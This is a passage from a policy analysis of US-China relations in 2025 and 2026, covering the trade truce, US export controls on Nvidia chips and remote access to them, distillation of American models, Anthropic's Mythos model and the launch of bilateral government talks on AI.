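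None of these steps ended the truce. Gupta argues that the Trump administration used the FCC partly because its orders were less provocative than new export controls from BIS, and that Beijing chose equally limited responses. Each government seems to know fairly well what the other will tolerate.

### Stability, and what it cost

Supporters of the truce can point to the measures that did not take effect. China's rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended them first. The rules would have required car factories, chipmakers and weapons suppliers in many countries to get Chinese permission for ordinary shipments. The threatened 100 per cent tariff did not take effect either. When the first year ended, both governments renewed their suspensions. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that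 China welcomed the extension as a source of stability. Cheng Dawei, an economist at Renmin University, told Ma of the Global Times that such steps were "an anchor of stability for markets". The Global Times is state-run, but foreign companies with factories in China have reasons to agree.

Critics answer that the United States traded a national security rule for this calm. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the old ownership standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security". Six weeks later it restored that standard for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) does not claim that the danger had fallen, and BIS issued it without considering the public comments on the original rule. Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview, and lawyers at ArentFox Schiff remarked that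 the news did not come from BIS.

The US paused the affiliates rule in exchange for minerals, so either it accepted a security risk or BIS had exaggerated the need for the rule. In both cases, Chinese negotiators had reason to think that other controls might be negotiable. The limits on design software had already gone from security restriction to bargaining chip, in a shorter time. In November 2025, MOFCOM said that the two countries would keep discussing what should follow the one-year pause, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

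American officials can reasonably defend the truce on security grounds. A shortage of magnets for aircraft and missiles also threatens national security, and a government may sensibly give up a less important control to remove a greater danger. But China kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users, so the truce helped American carmakers more than the armed forces, at least directly.

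The same criticism applies to China. MOFCOM justified Notice No. 61 by the need "to safeguard national security" and suspended it within a month.

The critics are more convincing about the affiliates rule and the software limits, which the United States used in bargaining, than about export controls as a whole. The truce left the main chip rules in place, and Trump's decisions to allow some sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips were separate from its published terms. In May 2026, CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* still listed export controls among the disputes on which the leaders had made little progress. The bargain may do lasting harm by giving each government a reason to write more restrictions, since both have now seen that lifting a new one can win a concession.

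### The January deadline and the Miami summit

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Gupta expected the leaders to renew the truce, probably for a year. They extended it by only two months. Bessent announced this on 23 September after meeting He, and explained that they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent did not promise to finish such a deal by January. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that MOFCOM also confirmed the extension had been on the agenda.

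The short extension keeps pressure on both sides but leaves companies planning around a deadline every few weeks. BIS wrote the first suspension of the affiliates rule so that the rule would return automatically when the suspension ended. If the extension works the same way, the rule will return after 10 January unless officials act. The suspension of China's October controls would end at the same time, while the gallium ban would stay suspended for another 17 days.

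Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November without completing a larger trade deal. Analysts warned that new American limits on AI chips, the unfinished tariff agreement and political change in Washington would test the relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The leaders next plan to meet at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before most of the suspensions expire. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, American preparations suggested as early as July that the bilateral meeting would matter more than the summit. The main unfinished business is a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts that the two sides proposed in September. China has tied further purchases of American farm goods to those cuts,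 and the United States wants faster deliveries of rare earths. If the presidents cannot settle these questions in Miami, another short extension looks more likely than a return to the restrictions of October 2025, since both governments have already agreed to one.

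## US limits on chips and models for China, 2025 to 2026

The trade truce left the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 in force, but the Trump administration changed how it applied them during negotiations. It stopped sales of one Nvidia chip in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and then agreed to license a much stronger chip. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again with a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

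### The H20 and the 15 per cent arrangement

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule. Its total processing performance, the score used in that rule, is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for controls on a chip of its size. The H20's limited processing speed makes it poor for training models, but it reads data from its memory quickly, which often matters more when running a finished model for users.

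In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, a month after the London trade talks, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences. Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London, and Lutnick linked the resumption of sales to the supply of magnets.

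In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement also weakened the security argument for the restriction, since the payments would not make the chips less useful to a military.

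At the end of July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to control or track it. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take a 25 per cent share of the sales. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

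| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | About 15,800 | About 36,000 |
| Memory speed, gigabytes a second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| US policy on sales to China | Licence needed since April 2025; sales allowed from that summer | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | Officials presume denial |

By this score, an H200 is nearly seven times as fast as an H20, and a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H200. Some of Nvidia's newer chips are faster still.

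BIS put Trump's decision into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge an application case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B200 fails both tests. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

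- American customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the sale
- production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

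If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 500,000 to China.

The testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing. The new licensing policy took effect alongside a higher tariff on chips with the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Customs officers charge the tariff when the chips arrive, so the government avoids openly taxing exports.

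The change applied only to chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to put the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial, but it could rent time on chips that someone else owned there.

### Many approvals, few deliveries

Export licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export control law to publish some of them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Of the approved chips, Tencent and its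 subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000.

Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, so not all the approvals show BIS overriding the Pentagon. But the approvals are difficult to reconcile with BIS's argument in 2022 that civilian and military users in China are too hard to tell apart. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

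The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On 14 July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to* (2026). The "very small quantity" Kessler described included chips sent to Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

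Sales then rose for a few months. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

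These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, about 9 per cent of the number BIS approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the estimate is too high. If Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all the stock arrived after mid-July.

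By the autumn, China's own import restrictions limited its supply of H200s more than American licences did, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power.

### Why renting was legal

A company in China can use chips in a data centre abroad without any hardware entering the country. It sends its data and program to the data centre over the internet, the chips there do the calculations, and the data centre sends back the results.

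BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover remote access to computing power, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2009 conclusion predated the training of frontier models. By the 2020s, a Chinese AI company could lawfully use chips it was barred from buying in China by renting them in countries such as Malaysia.

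Members of Congress had objected for some time. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. BIS was working on its own rule, which Wiley and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called long-awaited.

The immediate pressure came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in the second week of November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

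In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and the two departments referred only to crimes that "may have occurred". Singapore's government has confirmed investigating possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia.

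Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said "I understand both sides of it". If Trump was right, officials delayed an enforcement measure to protect the truce, although its published terms did not require the delay.

### The rule of November 2026

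BIS released the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, while Trump and Xi were at the summit in Shenzhen. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies at once but BIS may revise it after reading public comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped draft this new restriction on Chinese companies, also leads the trade talks with China.

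#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The main part of the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (which here includes Hong Kong), Russia or Iran.

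"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across all the chips that serve such customers. An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, or about 330 B200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with roughly the same score as the H200, or about 32 million points in total. The limit is a little over a third of that.

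According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and copy data so that they function as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also applies when the customer changes. If an operator buys chips to serve a bank in Jakarta and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export.

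The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) commits BIS to reviewing applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban on renting chips. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares much of the ordinary foreign business of companies such as ByteDance, but someone will have to check that chips rented for recommendations aren't also used to train frontier models.

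The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. This part of the rule does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a Chinese customer rents them.

Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster noted that BIS made contestable claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal. Operators had relied on advice that BIS itself gave in 2009 and 2014.

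#### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be passed on to forbidden users. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the chip licences that a Malaysian competitor needs.

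The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned governments that they could face import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system if they tolerate evasion.

#### Chip designers, foundries and packagers

Many companies design chips and pay a factory, called a foundry, to make them. Another company may then package the chips, mounting and connecting them so that they can go into a computer. A Chinese company could secretly order powerful AI chips from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea through a small design firm in a third country. In 2024 researchers found that Huawei's AI processors contained TSMC-made parts that Huawei was not allowed to order.

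The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that rule, officials presume that an advanced logic chip from a foundry is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if, for example, it shows that BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if an approved packager confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

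The November rule removes some of these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. South Korea's Electronic Times reported that BIS had sharply narrowed the fast route through approved packagers, to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies abroad (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The article warned that Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies could lose work.

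Designers can still apply for approved status until the end of 2026 under an April 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The licence requirements for data centres and the five countries take effect, along with the foundry changes |
| 31 December 2026 | Applications for approved designer status close |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rule close |
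| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit |

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). The rule's success will depend on what data centre operators can learn about their customers. BIS expects operators to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, a task similar to the one the suspended affiliates rule gave exporters.

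### Access to American models

A Chinese company without enough chips can also learn from someone else's model through distillation. The developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

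David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax.

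Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation and has long supported tight chip controls. The figures show the number of exchanges but not how much the Chinese models improved as a result. However, Anthropic could see its own traffic, which few outsiders can check.

Export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation, because distillers need only a model's answers. BIS has historically held that foreigners' use of software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created a control on model weights, the adjusted numbers that make up a trained model, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce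 the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the category for model weights.

BIS can still require a licence for a particular company's product by sending the company a letter, as it did with chip design software in 2025. Companies have also set their own limits. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies.

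### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

The best evidence that US chip limits constrain Chinese AI developers comes from the developers themselves, who have little reason to speak well of American policy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having trained it with less computation than the leading American developers used.

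Prices in China also suggest scarcity. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026), a seller's quote for an eight-chip H200 server in late October 2026 was about three times its level a year earlier. A university's purchase record from that month lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. But one quote and one purchase are weak evidence, and China's own import limits would raise prices just as American controls would.

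Chinese companies have kept producing strong models. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This short gap suggests that the controls have not kept China out of advanced AI, though the estimate doesn't measure how large the gap would have been without them.

DeepSeek's success with V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared. The company used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed, like the A800, for lawful sale under the 2022 rule. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, and some may have benefited from distillation. Models built this way are weak evidence of what these developers could do if the controls worked as intended.

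Another objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by shielding them from American competition. The H200 case partly tests this, because the Chinese government held back imports even after the United States offered the chip. By 2026, at least, Beijing was willing to protect its chipmakers itself. American controls probably helped persuade it, since a supplier that has cut off sales once can do so again, but lifting them for the H200 did not reverse the decision.

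The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat by making computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. Estimates of the delay in months are much less certain, especially for the period since H200 sales began.

### Were chips ever on the agenda of the AI talks?

Chip controls have apparently never been on the agreed agenda of the official AI talks. American officials kept them off the agenda in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese delegation complained about them. The stated subject of the dialogue announced in September 2026 is "risks and benefits", which is broad enough for Chinese officials to raise chips.

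The two governments have discussed chips in other settings, including the 2025 trade talks. After meeting Xi in Busan, Trump said they had discussed chips but not Blackwell. When Trump allowed the H200 sales that December, he wrote that Xi had "responded positively". Reuters later described the result as a licensing agreement that the two governments had negotiated, but its terms are in a US regulation, which BIS can change without China's consent.

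Keeping chips out of the AI talks has become harder in practice because Bessent worked on the AI incident channel and his department helped write the remote access rule.

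## Why AI talks resumed in May 2026

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Trump's officials took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI than Biden's. For more than a year after January 2025, the two governments discussed AI mostly in disputes over chips. American officials then changed their minds in about five weeks, after one company announced a new model. At a summit in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new government talks.

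### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

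Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. None of the named partners was Chinese. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". The company had a commercial reason to make its product sound impressive, but the software's maintainers could check its reports, and they patched all the flaws described above.

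The Treasury took the warning especially seriously. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks told Treasury officials that advanced models could endanger systems such as Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs for transfers between banks. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of those payments if it failed. In April, Bessent discussed Mythos with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of the largest banks. Bessent also led the trade talks with China, so one of the most worried officials in Washington was already in regular contact with the Chinese government.

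The danger to American banks gave the administration a reason to talk to China because Chinese companies would probably have models like Mythos soon. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put Chinese developers six to twelve months behind Mythos, and a CAISI estimate that DeepSeek's V4 model trailed the best American ones by about eight months. If American companies restricted access to such models and Chinese companies did not, criminals and terrorists could get them from China. American reviews of new models would also give Chinese developers time to catch up, unless China reviewed its own.

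Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for shutting China out. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that they came to worry that American companies might build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Chinese researchers had also started to take extreme risks more seriously than their government's delegation had in Geneva. Singer (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for such risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's.

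### Preparing for the summit

On 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the summit agenda, including threats from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks. The subjects would include models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using freely available AI tools.

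Bessent was leading the US side. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* reported that China had so far involved Vice Finance Minister Liao Min, but Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* reported that it had not yet formally chosen anyone. Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* reported that Liao also attended Bessent's meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng in South Korea just before the summit. China was therefore preparing for the AI talks at least partly through its trade officials.

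A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a "channel of communication" on AI but had not decided how formal it should be. Bessent said in a CNBC interview broadcast on 14 May that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Bessent said the United States would contribute "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world".

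Chinese negotiators would have found it hard to accept talks on that basis. On the same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent's aim would also burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and keep, while the leading American developers run their best models on their own servers and can cut off a suspicious user. A rule against letting powerful models reach non-state groups would force some Chinese companies to change how they release models.

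### What each government announced

On 17 May, the White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The list covers aircraft, beef, farm purchases, rare earths and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

Two days later, a reporter from China's state broadcaster asked the foreign ministry about AI. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Guo spoke of developing AI and improving its governance but did not mention risk, and he gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

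The record was weaker than the one from Woodside in 2023, when both governments mentioned AI talks in their readouts. This time the American position appeared only in interviews and remarks to reporters. The Asia Society treated the missing American statement as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks. That may be right, but the omission is weak evidence of whether the administration meant to hold them. The White House wrote its fact sheet for farmers and manufacturers, and Bessent named "AI protocols" as one of the trip's three most important achievements.

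Trade Representative Greer said the leaders had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. In Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese delegation had quickly turned the conversation to these controls.

### Guardrails between competitors

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Trump's answer when Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI. He said they had talked about it, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Shortly afterwards he added, "we want to have some guardrails."

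Trump had a point on both counts. Safety measures usually take time. If American developers wait 30 days for government tests and Chinese developers do not, the Americans lose about an eighth of an eight-month lead. Each government might rather have both countries be careful than neither, but each would gain most if only the other slowed down. Neither can easily see what the other's companies are doing, so both may decline a limit they would accept if they could be sure the other side was keeping it.

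The two countries can cooperate more easily on keeping hacking tools from criminals. Each benefits when the other's companies deny these tools to ransomware gangs, even if both countries keep building stronger models. Bessent could therefore support such guardrails while insisting that the United States stay ahead. Each country still depends on the other, because once a developer in either one publishes a dangerous model, the other country's precautions become much less effective.

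Some Chinese observers suspect a different motive, because they think the United States proposes guardrails when its lead in a technology is small and relies on restrictions when its lead is large. Bessent said the opposite, that talks were possible because the American lead was secure. Either way, Chinese officials had reason to wonder whether the guardrails were meant to protect that lead.

### The June executive order

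Bessent had also advised colleagues that the government should review powerful models before their release. People in the AI industry objected, and the White House assured them that any reviews would be voluntary. According to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent disagreed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about who was responsible for what, and thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on Mythos.

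Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump signed a version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes this version as scaled back. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text was almost the same as a draft Politico published on 22 May, so either the leaked draft already contained the cuts or the cuts were small.

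The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process that works as follows:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a secret set of tests for a model's hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
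3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect important systems.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. It deals only with hacking, so a model would not count as "covered" just because it could help someone design a dangerous biological virus.

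The order gave American negotiators a federal process to describe in the talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander pointed out. Before June, they would have been asking China to control its developers without having such a process at home. But the tests are classified because publishing them could reveal what the NSA can do. American officials can tell their Chinese counterparts that a threshold exists, but not where it is, which makes it hard to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

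The administration soon went beyond voluntary measures. By late June the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos for ordinary customers. According to the Asia Society, the department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable both models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Anthropic had to negotiate to bring them back, and by October it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals. MacCarthy and Schonander called the episode a "debacle". The episode showed that the government could take a model off the market without a licensing law, and that companies and foreign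 governments could not predict when it would do so.

### Who can test and who can decide

The Asia Society's analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models are usually not the people who can decide what happens to the models.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories; NSA for hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutes |
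| Security | NSA, CISA, national cyber director | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Industry | Commerce Department; White House science office | Planning commission; industry and science ministries |
| Control over releases | No general power, though Commerce can use export controls | Cyberspace Administration |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury for these talks | Foreign ministry; commerce and finance officials on trade |
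| Political authority | Trump and close advisers | Xi and the Communist Party's top leaders |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The NSA has much more influence and knows a lot about hacking, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so including it in early talks with China would be awkward. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in top secret facilities since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The June order does not name the department.

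China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a public chatbot off the market, a power American officials lack, because developers must submit security assessments and register with it. But the agency works mainly on online content and data, and does not specialise in judging whether a model could attack a power grid. A standards committee under its guidance has published a framework that lists extreme risks, including misuse in hacking and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control over AI. No Chinese agency, however, has both the skill to test for these risks and the power to act on the results.

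The foreign ministry, which speaks for China in international AI talks, cannot give orders to the planning commission, the security ministries or the military. He Lifeng ranks higher and runs the trade negotiations, but other leaders oversee most of AI policy. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, is responsible for science and technology, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role in the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. Any promise He Lifeng made to Bessent about Chinese models would need their support.

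### CAISI and CnAISDA

If the governments want technical experts to meet regularly, the obvious candidates are CAISI and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutes launched in February 2025. The two are different kinds of organisation, despite their similar names.

| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Government centre within the Commerce Department's standards institute | Network of existing institutes, not a government agency |
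| Tests models itself | Yes | No, but several members do |
| Access to developers | Voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI | Good relations with leading Chinese developers, but less involvement in their testing |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The administration was reducing CAISI's public role as it prepared for talks that would need the centre's staff. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. In June administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the executive order, which requires officials to consult CAISI's parent institute but does not mention CAISI.

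CnAISDA has the support of respected figures such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a national committee on AI governance. However, it cannot speak for the Chinese government, and its members have different specialities. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the Entity List since 2025, so the Commerce Department would be inviting an organisation it has restricted. The Asia Society hopes the talks will lead China to give a few members a clear role in testing. It also reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers at international meetings, so the two groups would have almost no working relationship to build on.

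### What Treasury leadership means

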